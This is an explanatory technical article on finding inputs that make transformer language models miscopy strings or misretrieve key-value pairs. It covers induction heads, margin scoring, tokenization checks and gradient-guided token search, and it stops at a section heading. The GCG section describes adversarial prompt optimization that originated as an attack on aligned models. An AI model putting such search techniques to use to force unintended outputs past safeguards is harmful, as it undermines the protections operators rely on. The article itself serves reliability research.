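# Searching for inputs that make transformers miscopy or misretrieve

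## How transformers copy and look up text, and why failures are searched for

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It takes in a text, called the context, and predicts what comes next. Much of this prediction involves repeating something already in the context, such as a surname, a variable in a program, or an account number from three pages earlier. Copying means reproducing a string from the context piece by piece. Lookup means returning the item in the context that belongs to a given key, name or position. Transformers do both so reliably on ordinary text that mistakes are hard to collect, so researchers search for inputs that cause them.

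### Tokens, logits and attention

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. Different tokens can have very similar embeddings. For *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model from scratch. Its vocabulary has separate tokens for "National" with and without a leading space, but their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 would mean that the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

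The model's layers update the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, but researchers studying errors usually take the token with the highest logit as the output, so that the same input always gives the same answer.

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The output of the head at position $i$ is

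$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)}.$$

The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ measures how well the key at position $j$ matches the query at position $i$. Most models divide these scores by a constant. The softmax then turns them into weights that add up to one, and the head returns the weighted sum of the value vectors. The sum includes only the current and earlier positions, because a model that predicts the next token has no access to later ones.

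Attention weight never falls entirely on one position. If the right position scores 5 and all the others score 0, the right one receives 60 percent of the weight among 100 positions, but only 13 percent among 1,000. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) lists this dilution as one possible cause of retrieval errors in long inputs.

### Induction heads

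The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works with a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer. In a text of the form `A B … A`, the next token should be `B`. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the token before and adds information about it to the current vector, so the vector at `B` includes the information that `A` came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query vector from the current token, the second `A`, and its key vectors from the information the previous-token head added. The query best matches the key at `B`, so the head attends there. The value vector at that position encodes `B`, and when the head adds it to the current position, the logit of `B` goes up.

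After the model writes `B`, the same steps run again from `B`, so the pair can reproduce whole passages. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads promote "sat on the mat".

The two heads form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. The circuit needs at least two layers and works for any `A` and `B`. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model cannot have memorized. They worked out the mechanism in detail only for small attention-only models. The evidence that large models use the same circuit is more indirect.

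Such a circuit is often useful on ordinary text. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7 percent of tokens in their training text completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. This is a generous estimate of how often the circuit helps, because the first token of the pair may also have been followed by other tokens earlier in the context. When they left all these tokens out of the training objective, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than that of a normally trained model. This ability evidently comes largely from repetition in the training text.

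### Two ways to copy a string

The simple induction head matches a single token. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two algorithms for copying longer strings exactly. Position matching finds the source token with the same index as the output token, so the fourth token of the copy is the fourth token of the source, regardless of the surrounding tokens. Context matching takes the last few tokens of the copy so far, finds similar text in the source, and outputs the token that follows it.

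Position matching is correct for every string, but it is awkward for a transformer to implement. In most current models, attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, and the distance from the copy back to its source depends on the length of the string. With one separator between source and copy, a head that always attends eleven positions back will copy eleven-token strings perfectly and shift every ten-token string by one place. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with purely relative positions can copy all binary strings of up to five digits. Two layers are enough, up to a length that grows with the size of the model's weights. A deeper model that does not match by position therefore had the capacity to do so but failed to learn the method.

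Context matching is easier to build from attention heads than position matching, but it does not always copy correctly. Suppose the source string is `k a b m a b t` and the model has written `k a b`, so the next token should be `m`. Matching on the last token, `b`, or the last two, `a b`, finds two places in the source, one followed by `m` and the other by `t`. Only matching on all three tokens singles out the first. A run of tokens that occurs twice can make any match no longer than the run ambiguous. Attention is a weighted average, so a head that finds two equally good matches blends them. The logits of `m` and `t` both rise, and small differences in score determine which is higher. Position matching would have returned the fourth source token, `m`.

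In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by matching runs of $n$ tokens, and proved that its error rate is lower than the probability that the source contains the same run twice. For random strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ symbols, that probability is below $L^2D^{-n}$. With an alphabet of 26 letters, strings of 300 letters and runs of five, the bound is about 0.8 percent, so a model that relied wholly on five-token matches would look nearly faultless on random strings.

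Jelassi and colleagues found something close to that. They trained transformers of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters, then tested one on strings with a planted duplicate run. Accuracy held roughly steady for duplicates of up to four tokens and began to drop at five. This model had a positional scheme designed to make such matching easy, and training on random strings did little to favor a better method, so the five-token threshold should not be assumed to hold for other models.

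Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models mix the two algorithms, which would explain why even the leading models of 2026 miscopy long, repetitive strings. The model whose internals they examined most closely was a small two-layer one trained only to copy. Some of its attention went to the separators around the source string, which position matching would need as fixed landmarks, and some followed the diagonal pattern typical of induction heads.

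### Looking up a value by its key

Lookup can fail in much the same ways, and it makes a handier test case because the answer is a single token. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, use a task known as associative recall, in which a list of key-value pairs comes first and a query key last:

`A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C`

The correct next token is `3`, the value that stands after `C` in the list. The wrong values `2`, `9` and `1` are also in plain view, which makes it easy to say what the model returned instead. This list is the running example for the search methods below. (The vocabulary is unfortunate. A key in the list is a token such as `C`, whereas every position in the text, whatever it contains, has a key vector and a value vector inside each attention head.)

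An induction circuit solves the task directly. The previous-token head writes information about `C` onto the `3`, and the `C` at the end matches that information. Arora and colleagues checked this in small transformers trained on lists of 32 pairs. They corrupted the relevant key, which reduced the probability of the right answer from about 100 percent to about 5 percent, then restored the original internal vector at one position at a time, just before the second layer. Restoring the vector at the value token brought the probability back to about 100 percent, while restoring it at the key or the final query left the probability near 5 percent. The link between key and value is therefore stored at the value token by the time the second layer runs.

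Larger models use position too. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" followed by a question, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They swapped internal vectors between pairs of prompts built so that different retrieval mechanisms would give different answers, and found three mechanisms. Applied to the list above, a positional mechanism returns the second value because `C` is in the second pair; a lexical mechanism returns the value bound to `C`; and a reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the `3`. In one of the smaller models, with 20 groups in the context, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of the outcomes in the middle. Many of the remaining answers there came from entries close to the indicated position.

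The model can therefore get `3` wrong in more than one way. If it locates the position imprecisely, it should output a neighbour's value, `2` or `9`. If it matches the key poorly, it should output the value of whichever other key has the embedding most similar to that of `C`. Telling these apart requires actual errors, which are hard to collect.

### Why random testing finds too few errors

Arora and colleagues' transformers reached 100 percent accuracy on a test set of 320 examples. That was ample for comparing architectures, but it is weak evidence about rare errors, because a perfect score on 320 random examples excludes only error rates above about 0.9 percent at 95 percent confidence.

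Bigger samples help less than one might hope. Suppose a model returns the wrong value for one list in ten million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave each method they tested a budget of $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs of the model. On that budget, random testing would yield on average

$$65{,}536\times 10^{-7}\approx 0.007$$

failures. About one such test in 150 would turn up any failure at all, and the other 149 would look exactly like tests of a model that never errs. A hundred failures would take around a billion runs. Brute force on this scale is possible for very small models. Wu and Hilton ran more than four billion random inputs per setting through models of one, two and four layers, in order to have true frequencies to compare their estimates with. But the cost rises with the size of the model, and most of the expense goes on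 inputs that the model handles correctly.

Errors this rare still matter in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At one error in ten million, a billion lookups would produce about a hundred wrong answers. The risk is higher for copying because every token has to be right. If each token of a thousand-token string independently has that same chance of error, about one copy in ten thousand contains a mistake.

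The errors may also cluster in kinds of input that a random sample rarely includes. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on "flip-flop" strings, which consist of instructions to write a bit, read it back or ignore what follows. Each read must return the bit most recently written, so the task amounts to lookup with a single key whose value keeps changing. In training, 80 percent of the randomly drawn instructions were "ignore". The models could appear perfect on new strings drawn the same way. But sporadic errors appeared when the researchers raised the share to 98 percent, which puts long gaps between a write and the next read, or lowered it to 10 percent. Both kinds of string can occur in the training distribution, but very rarely. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, made no errors in any of 100 training runs, so the difficulty of the task itself does not explain the transformers' errors.

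Liu and colleagues had to guess which strings would be hard. A search is meant to avoid that guesswork. It makes small changes to the input, measures whether each one brings the model closer to an error, and continues from those that do.

A researcher wants many failures because a single one could have almost any cause. With fifty wrong answers to lists like the one above, the researcher can sort them, say by whether the model returned a neighbouring value or the value of a similar key. The researcher can then pair a failing list with a nearly identical one that the model gets right, and swap internal vectors between the two to find the component responsible. Knowing the kind of failure also helps with repair. When Liu and colleagues added the rare sorts of string to the training data, errors fell much further than under any other remedy they tried, and they detected no errors in 6 of 25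 runs. Penalties that pushed the attention heads to concentrate their weight also reduced errors, by about a factor of ten, but some of the sharpened heads then concentrated it on the wrong position.

### What a search returns

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars have long had the same problem of rare failures, and they separate three tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines these as finding any case in which the system violates a requirement (falsification), finding the most likely such case, and estimating the probability of failure. A plain search for failing inputs is falsification. It might find a specific list for which the model returns `9` instead of `3`, and anyone with the model can rerun that list to confirm that the failure exists. The number of failures found this way doesn't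 show how common they are, because the search steered towards them. Estimating their frequency requires sampling inputs with known probabilities and then reweighting the results.

A search that finds no failing input does little to show that none exists. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. They report that for the rarest outputs, input search often fails to find a single triggering input, even though such inputs existed. Proving that there are none requires formal verification, which Corso and colleagues describe as hard to scale to large systems.

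A search that may put any token anywhere can end at an off-manifold input, a jumble of fragments unlike any text the model was trained on or is likely to receive in use. An error on such an input could come from a weakness that also causes errors on ordinary text, or it could be specific to the jumble, and we can't tell which from the failing input alone.

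## Defining an error and the inputs allowed in the search

A search that tries thousands of token replacements will usually find some that improve its score without causing a retrieval error. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand what the right answer is, how to measure how close the model is to an error, which tokens may change, and which outputs count as failures.

### Keeping the right answer well defined

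The answer to the list `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C` is `3`. Suppose that the search may replace any token, and that its score is simply the logit of `3`, the lower the better. One replacement gives:

`A 2 C 7 F 9 D 1 C`

If the search replaces the source token `3` with `7` and the model outputs `7`, the model has looked up the value correctly. But a program that still treats `3` as the answer will see its logit collapse and record a success for the search. To avoid this, the researcher can freeze the source token or recompute the answer after every replacement. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for acronyms that GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, completes wrongly. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should answer "O". Their search changed only the third word,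 whose first letter is the answer, so the target letter has to be recomputed for each new word.

Replacing `F` with `C` causes a different problem:

`A 2 C 3 C 9 D 1 C`

Now `C` has two values, and the list doesn't determine whether `3` or `9` is correct. The same problem arises in JSON, a common format for key-value data. Its standard says only that names within an object "SHOULD be unique" and warns that software may behave unpredictably when they are not (alexwlchan, *duplicate names in json*). Many programs keep the last value. The MySQL database kept the first until Hatlen (2017) reported the discrepancy in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*.

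A search can forbid duplicate keys, or it can state a rule such as "latest occurrence wins" in the prompt and recompute the answer accordingly. Wang and Sun (2025) took the second approach in *Unable to Forget*, telling models that the values of certain keys were being updated and asking for the current value of each. The choice of rule affects the difficulty as well as the answer. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models identical streams of updates and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. When every key occurred 300 times, average accuracy was about 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest. A search that allows duplicates will therefore find errors caused by competing values, so it is a poor test of plain lookup.

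Some edits preserve the correct answer but make the test unreliable. If `9` becomes `3`, a model that reads that pair by mistake will still output the right value, which hides the error. If `2` becomes `C`, the list starts `A C C 3`. The correct value for `C` is still `3` when the list is read in pairs, but an induction head that looks for whatever followed `C` now has two candidates, `C` and `3`. Drawing keys and values from separate sets of tokens, and using each value only once, prevents both problems.

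### Choosing the score

Let $z_v(x)$ be the logit of token $v$ after input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct token. The margin is

$$m(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{v\ne y}z_v(x).$$

A negative margin is an error, regardless of which wrong token scores highest. The margin can also change while the output stays the same, so a search can use it to identify replacements that bring the list closer to causing an error. An error count couldn't guide the search until the first error was found.

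*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured margins while Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, copied passages from its context. Most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, while the margins of errors clustered near zero. In one case, the model wrote `Ipv` for `IPv` while copying a random string, with a margin just below zero.

Many searches minimize the margin loss instead:

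$$L(x)=\max\bigl(m(x)+\kappa,\,0\bigr),\qquad \kappa\ge 0.$$

With $\kappa=2$, the loss reaches zero when a wrong token leads by at least 2. This margin is needed because a very small lead can disappear when the same model runs on different hardware. Once the loss is zero, a larger lead doesn't reduce it further, so the search can start on another list. However, a program that saves only inputs with zero loss discards narrow errors, which were typical in Zhang and colleagues' measurements.

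The margin also depends on which tokens the correct one is compared with. Suppose the correct value is `3`, and the logits are 8 for `3`, 6.5 for `9` and 8.5 for a line break. Over the whole vocabulary, the margin is −0.5, which counts as an error. Among the four values in the list, it is +1.5, so the model ranked the correct value first. García-Carrasco and colleagues measured performance the second way, comparing the correct letter only with other capital letters. This isolates the choice among answers, but it can count the model as correct when it would have written something else.

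Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H(x)=-\sum_v p_v(x)\log p_v(x),$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy needs no correct answer, which makes it convenient for exploring, and Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, use it to look for tokens that a model cannot repeat. It is a poor guide to wrong answers, though. If the model gives `9` a probability of 99 percent and `3` the remaining 1 percent, the entropy is 0.06 (with natural logarithms). If it gives `3` a probability of 40 percent and spreads the rest evenly over sixty other tokens, the entropy is 3.1. A search for high entropy would prefer the second output, which is correct, and pass over the first, a confident error.

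To look for a particular error, a researcher can search for inputs that raise the logit $z_w(x)$ of a chosen wrong token $w$. Choosing `9`, for example, tests whether the model can be made to return the neighbouring value. This score alone is unreliable because all the logits can rise together. If `9` goes from 6.5 to 10 while `3` goes from 8 to 12, the score improves but the model is further from an error. The difference $z_w(x)-z_y(x)$ avoids this problem. When it is positive, the model cannot output `3`, although a third token might have a higher logit than both. Either score will tend to miss lists on which the model would return `2` or `1`.

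### Choosing what may change

The search space consists of the positions that may change and the tokens that may go there. It determines what a failure can show.

If the search changes only filler, such as words between the list and the final `C`, every pair stays intact. An error then shows that irrelevant text can disrupt the lookup, provided that the text really is irrelevant. A search over the whole vocabulary could write `C 9` into the filler, which would bring back the duplicate key, or write what amounts to an instruction to answer `9`. The search therefore needs to draw filler from a word list without keys, values or commands.

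Changing the distractor keys `A`, `F` and `D` is a more direct test of matching. If some choice of these keys makes the model return `9` while `C 3` and the query stay fixed, the likely causes are similarity between keys and the way the model locates the pair. For this test, the researcher has to decide when two keys are the same. A reader sees the same letter in `C` with and without a leading space, so a list with both tokens effectively has a duplicate key.

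A search that changes the copied string can find which strings are hard to copy, but its margins are harder to compare with the original string's. A model may give `7` a lower logit than `3` in almost any context, so replacing `3` with `7` can lower the margin even when the attention heads find the source token just as well.

The choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of positions. García-Carrasco and colleagues drew replacements from a list of single-token nouns, because changing the parts of a multi-token word independently can produce nonsense. An error on familiar words is more likely to matter in ordinary use than one on arbitrary fragments. Searching the whole vocabulary allows the widest range of inputs, including off-manifold ones.

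Another advantage of small spaces is that a researcher can test every input. If the three distractor keys must be different capital letters other than `C`, there are $25\times24\times23=13{,}800$ possible lists. If none of them fails, the model is reliable on that whole space. If each of the three keys can be any of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{14}$ lists, far too many to run.

### Decoding and encoding again

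A search works on tokens, whereas people type text that a tokenizer converts into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which splits text into bytes and then merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens, but other token sequences can also produce that text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of " cat", which is normally one token, though a program could also assemble it from a space and "cat", or from smaller pieces. The number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

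*FragToken* (2026) states the test formally. If $D$ decodes tokens to text and $E$ encodes text as tokens, a sequence $\mathbf z$ is noncanonical when

$$\mathbf z\ne E(D(\mathbf z)).$$

Typed text can never produce a noncanonical token sequence. Models handle many of these sequences tolerably well, but not all. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, note that prompts with identical bytes can lead to different behavior. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes searches that keep the text fixed and look for a tokenization that changes a correct prediction. An apparent lookup error on a noncanonically tokenized list may therefore come from the tokenization rather than from the list's keys and values.

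To fix this, the researcher can decode each failing input, encode the text again and compare the tokens. If they differ, the researcher can discard the input, or run the new tokens and keep the case only if the model still fails. The check has to cover the whole prompt, because tokens that each come back unchanged alone can merge when adjacent. For example, " c" and "at" might become " cat". Wu and colleagues filter out single tokens that do not come back unchanged, which suits a search for single tokens.

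Choosing strings carefully avoids most tokenization problems. *Broken Tokens?* explains that byte-pair tokens do not cross the boundaries between words separated by spaces. If every key and value is a single token including its leading space, a list built from them will normally produce the same tokens when it is decoded and tokenized again. Wen and colleagues also made each unit a single token in their copying tests, writing binary strings with `0` and `1` for some models and with `000` and `111` for others.

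Text that a model wrote itself is an exception. *FragToken* points out that a model chooses tokens one at a time and may produce a noncanonical sequence. That sequence can then appear in the context.

### Other prompt wordings

Whether an input causes an error may depend on the exact wording of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to reproduce passages from scientific articles, and it copied 77 percent of them exactly. With one paraphrase of the instruction it copied 78 percent, and with another, 56 percent. For program code, a paraphrase raised the rate from 80 to 90 percent. The 21- and 10-point changes are larger than the differences many searches are meant to detect.

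The usual precaution is to repeat the test with several instructions that mean the same thing. Wu and colleagues confirm a token only if the model fails to repeat it with all three of their prompts. This removes flukes, but it also removes real errors that occur with only two of the three, so reporting how many prompts produced the error is more informative. Researchers can also use extra prompts to check whether the model has understood the task. Wang and Sun had models describe the goal before answering, and accuracy still declined in the same way as the number of updates grew.

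### Separating retrieval errors from other failures

A model can give the wrong output for reasons mostly unrelated to retrieval. The database company Chroma asked models to reproduce long runs of a repeated word with a single different word inserted. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.9 percent of the tasks, sometimes because the request might be a test for reproducing copyrighted text. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned nothing for 60 percent of the tasks because of a content filter, and Chroma dropped the model from the comparison. For the other models, Chroma excluded the cases with no attempt and reported their frequency separately.

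That rule makes sense for refusals, but it is hard to decide what else counts as no attempt. Chroma also put an output of endless dashes from Gemini 2.5 Pro in that category, though someone searching for copying failures would probably want to keep it. Chattaraj and Raj used a program to sort errors into types that a single error rate would have combined. In half of the errors on the first-value question, the model returned no value, and in most of the rest it returned another value of the right key.

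Formatting needs similar care. Part of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark requires the model to return contract clauses inside a JSON-style object. Qwen3-8B got 16 percent exactly right before fine-tuning and 96 percent after some fine-tuning on the task. This gain suggests that many of the original failures came from the required format or from misjudging which text to return, rather than from an inability to copy.

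For strings of `a` and `b`, Wen and colleagues extract only those letters from the response before scoring it, so added spaces don't count as errors. This method relies on the response containing only the copy, as instructed. If the response began with "Here is a copy", the extracted string would start with an extra `a`, and a correct copy would be scored as wrong. Keeping the raw output and reading a sample of the failures can help catch such cases.

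Stopping early is a copying error if the model produced the end-of-text marker, but not if it reached the limit on output length. For the strings of `a` and `b`, Wen and colleagues set that limit at four times the target length plus 128 tokens. The researcher should include the marker as the last token of the correct copy. The margin is then negative if the model stops early, because it ranked the marker above the next source token, or if it runs on, because it ranked another token above the marker. The top-ranked token shows which error occurred.

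### Scoring long copies

A long copy can be scored in two ways. In free generation the model writes the whole copy, each token following from what it has already written, and exact match asks whether the result equals the source. The alternative, called teacher forcing, supplies the correct copy as part of the input. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the procedure: a single pass through the model gives a prediction for every position, each based on a correct prefix. This yields a margin $m_t$ for every token $t$ of the copy, and the first error is at

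$$t^*=\min\{t:m_t<0\}.$$

If the model always outputs its top token, a single forward pass over the correct text finds the first error at the same position as free generation, because up to that point the model has generated the correct prefix itself. If all the margins are positive, the generated copy is exact. One pass therefore replaces a thousand generation steps for a thousand-token string. The pass can falsely flag an error when the model would have written the right text in different tokens, so the final check should use the decoded text.

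The methods differ in how they treat output after the first error. Suppose a model copying the earlier source string `k a b m a b t` confuses the two occurrences of `a b` and writes `k a b t`. It has made one wrong choice, but three tokens are missing. Chroma's score, which is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two texts, would count three. Errors also build up in translation. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that supplying the correct prefix in English-to-Chinese translation improved the second half of a sentence by 2.64 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the first half by 1.70.

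The first wrong token is the better measure for finding causes, because any errors after it may be consequences of it. Exact match is closer to what a user cares about, and it is the only option when a provider does not reveal logits. A search for miscopied strings can use the smallest margin, $\min_t m_t$, as its score. The average loss over all tokens is less suitable because it can rise without any error, as when a thousand margins fall from 9 to 5, and it hardly changes when a single margin falls from 9 to −0.1, which is enough to make the copy wrong.

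### A specification for the running example

The following search tests whether changing neighbouring keys can make a language model misread an unchanged key-value pair. The model is told that each key precedes its value and is asked for the value of the last key shown.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Starting list | `A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C`, if the model answers `3` under five wordings of the instruction |
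| Correct answer | The value directly after `C` in the list, which is always `3` |
| Positions that may change | The distractor keys `A`, `F` and `D` |
| Allowed tokens | 5,000 common nouns, each a single token with its leading space |
| Duplicates | Reject any list in which two keys are the same apart from spaces or capitals |
| Score | $\max(m+1,0)$, with the margin taken over the whole vocabulary |
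| Lookup error | A negative margin with `2`, `9` or `1` as the top token |
| Other failures | Record refusals, line breaks, end-of-text markers and all other tokens separately |
| Checks | Decode and encode the whole prompt, then rerun each failing list under all five wordings |
| Report | Every failing list, the number of wordings under which it fails, and the number of model runs |

The space contains about 125 billion lists, roughly thirty times as many inputs as Wu and Hilton ran through their very small models in each setting.

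## Gradient-guided token replacement

At each step, the search can replace one of a list's three distractor keys with one of 5,000 nouns. That gives about 15,000 neighbouring lists, and testing them all would take about 15,000 runs of the model. A gradient roughly estimates how each replacement would change the score, using about as much compute as three runs in total. The search then tests only a few hundred of the most promising replacements.

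### Scoring every replacement in one backward pass

A token can be represented as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. Software normally gets the same result by looking the embedding up, but only the multiplication can be differentiated with respect to the one-hot vector.

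Let $a$ be the current token at position $i$, $e_a$ its embedding, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that embedding. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has the entry $e_w\cdot g_i$ for each token $w$. Replacing $a$ with $w$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta L\approx e_w\cdot g_i-e_a\cdot g_i=(e_w-e_a)\cdot g_i.$$

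Suppose embeddings had two dimensions, with `F` at (1, 0) and " clock" at (2, 1), and the gradient of the loss at `F` were (−0.5, 0.2). Replacing `F` with " clock" would move the embedding by (1, 1), so the loss should change by about −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3.

A forward pass through the model computes the loss, and a backward pass, also used in training, computes $g_i$ for all positions at once. Scoring each possible replacement then takes one dot product, which is far less computation than running the model.

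The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly from one embedding to the other. It is reliable for very small changes, but replacing a token is rarely one.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to find small spelling changes that fool a news classifier. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". HotFlip ranks the possible changes by their estimated effect, without running the classifier on each one.

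*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added an exact test. It uses the gradient to select the $k$ most promising tokens for one position, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. The researchers were looking for prompts that make a model more accurate. In one task, which was close to lookup, BERT read a sentence stating a fact, such as an actor's birthplace, and then had to supply that fact. With optimized prompts, it answered correctly 91 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the true answers in the sentences with random ones and optimized the prompts again, accuracy fell to 56 percent, so many of the original answers had evidently come from memory. Lists of arbitrary keys and values avoid this problem because the model has no fact to remember.

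Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) appeared in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It differs from AutoPrompt only in where it compares replacements. AutoPrompt chooses one position first and compares replacements there, while GCG compares them at all the changeable positions. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for gibberish that would make a seven-billion-parameter chat model write a given sentence from Wikipedia. GCG succeeded for 40 percent of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 15 percent.

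### GCG step by step

For the lookup list, GCG works as follows.

```
Input:  starting list x
        changeable positions I      (the keys A, F and D)
        allowed tokens V            (5,000 nouns)
        loss L                      (the margin loss)
        k = 256, B = 256, T = 1000

best = x
repeat T times:
    run the model forwards and backwards on x to get the gradients
    for each position i in I:
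        pool[i] = the k tokens in V with the lowest estimated loss at i
    for b = 1 to B:
        y[b] = a copy of x
        pick a random position i in I
        replace token i of y[b] with a random token from pool[i]
    discard every y[b] that breaks a rule, such as the ban on duplicate keys
    run the model on the remaining lists to get their exact losses
    x = the y[b] with the lowest exact loss
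    if L(x) < L(best): best = x
return best
```

Each step therefore changes exactly one token. The candidate with the lowest loss replaces `x` even if its loss is higher than that of `x`, because the published algorithm compares the candidates only with one another. This lets the search escape some dead ends, but the last list may not be the best one, so the version above stores `best` separately. A search meant to collect many failures should also save every list with a negative margin.

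The parameter $k$ sets how much the search relies on the gradient, and adds no runs of the model. With $k=1$, the search considers only the top-ranked token at each position. With $k=5{,}000$, the pool contains every noun and the gradient has no influence. With $k=256$, the pool contains the top-ranked 5 percent of the nouns, or about half a percent of a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Most of the compute goes to the exact tests. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass for the gradient, then up to 256 forward passes for the candidates, so 1,000 steps take up to 257,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes. Cherepanova and Zou used these settings on 20-token prompts, and their searches took roughly 100 GPU hours for each set of 200 target sentences, or about half an hour per sentence. Short lists take less compute per run, and the search can stop as soon as it finds an error.

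Searching for a string that the model miscopies is more complicated. Under teacher forcing, the input contains both the source string and its correct copy, so replacing a source token means replacing its counterpart in the copy too. The estimated effect is the sum of the estimates at the two positions. But the replacement also changes the correct next token at the position where the model has to output the new token, and the gradient doesn't include that change. The search has to recompute the margin with the new correct token, and the exact test matters even more than it does for distractor keys.

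### Why candidates need an exact test

A single attention head is enough to show how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose that a list has 20 keys, and that the head gives the correct key a score of 4 and each of the 19 distractors a score of 0. The softmax gives the correct key an attention weight of

$$a_c=\frac{e^4}{e^4+19}=0.742,$$

and each distractor a weight of 0.014. Now a replacement raises the score of one distractor to 4.5. The correct key's weight falls to 0.336 and the distractor's rises to 0.554, so the head mostly retrieves the wrong value.

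To compare this with the estimate, take the margin to be the difference between the two weights, which starts at 0.728. Its derivative with respect to the distractor's score is

$$\frac{\partial(a_c-a_d)}{\partial s_d}=-a_c a_d-a_d(1-a_d)=-0.0235.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the increase of 4.5 predicts that the margin will fall by 0.106, to 0.623. It actually falls to −0.218, so the gradient estimate makes a replacement that hijacks the head look like a minor disturbance.

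Both terms of the derivative contain $a_d$, the weight that the distractor has before the change. A distractor that the head ignores therefore has almost no gradient, however much damage it could do with a different token in its place. The problem gets worse as the head gets sharper:

| | Correct key at 4, distractor raised to 4.5 | Correct key at 10, distractor raised to 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before | 0.728 | 0.999 |
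| Margin predicted by the gradient | 0.623 | 0.998 |
| True margin after | −0.218 | −0.245 |

In the second case, attention is saturated, with nearly all the weight on one position. The slope is about 260 times smaller than in the first case, although the replacement does slightly more harm. This makes rare errors harder to search for, because a model that almost never fails at lookup is likely to have saturated heads.

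The poor estimate distorts the ranking of replacements because a new token also affects other heads and layers, and some of those effects have ordinary gradients. If the loss depended only on the distractor's score, a token that raises the score more would still rank above one that raises it less. With the other effects included, a harmless replacement that lowers the margin by 0.15 through another component would rank above the hijacking token, whose predicted reduction is 0.106. When the head is saturated and the predicted reduction is 0.001, hundreds of harmless tokens might rank above the useful one and push it out of the pool.

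Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the ranking works in a real model. They were searching for short texts that strongly activate chosen features, which are directions in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model. Within the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, those near the top produced improvements hardly more often than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Across the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens did produce more improvements. The gradient also systematically undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. So it works as a coarse filter that now and then puts an excellent replacement near the top, which suits GCG's habit of sampling from a broad pool and testing what it draws. (The other obvious answer is to consider only tokens whose embeddings are close to the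 current one, as Wu and colleagues do.)

### Optimizing embeddings instead of tokens

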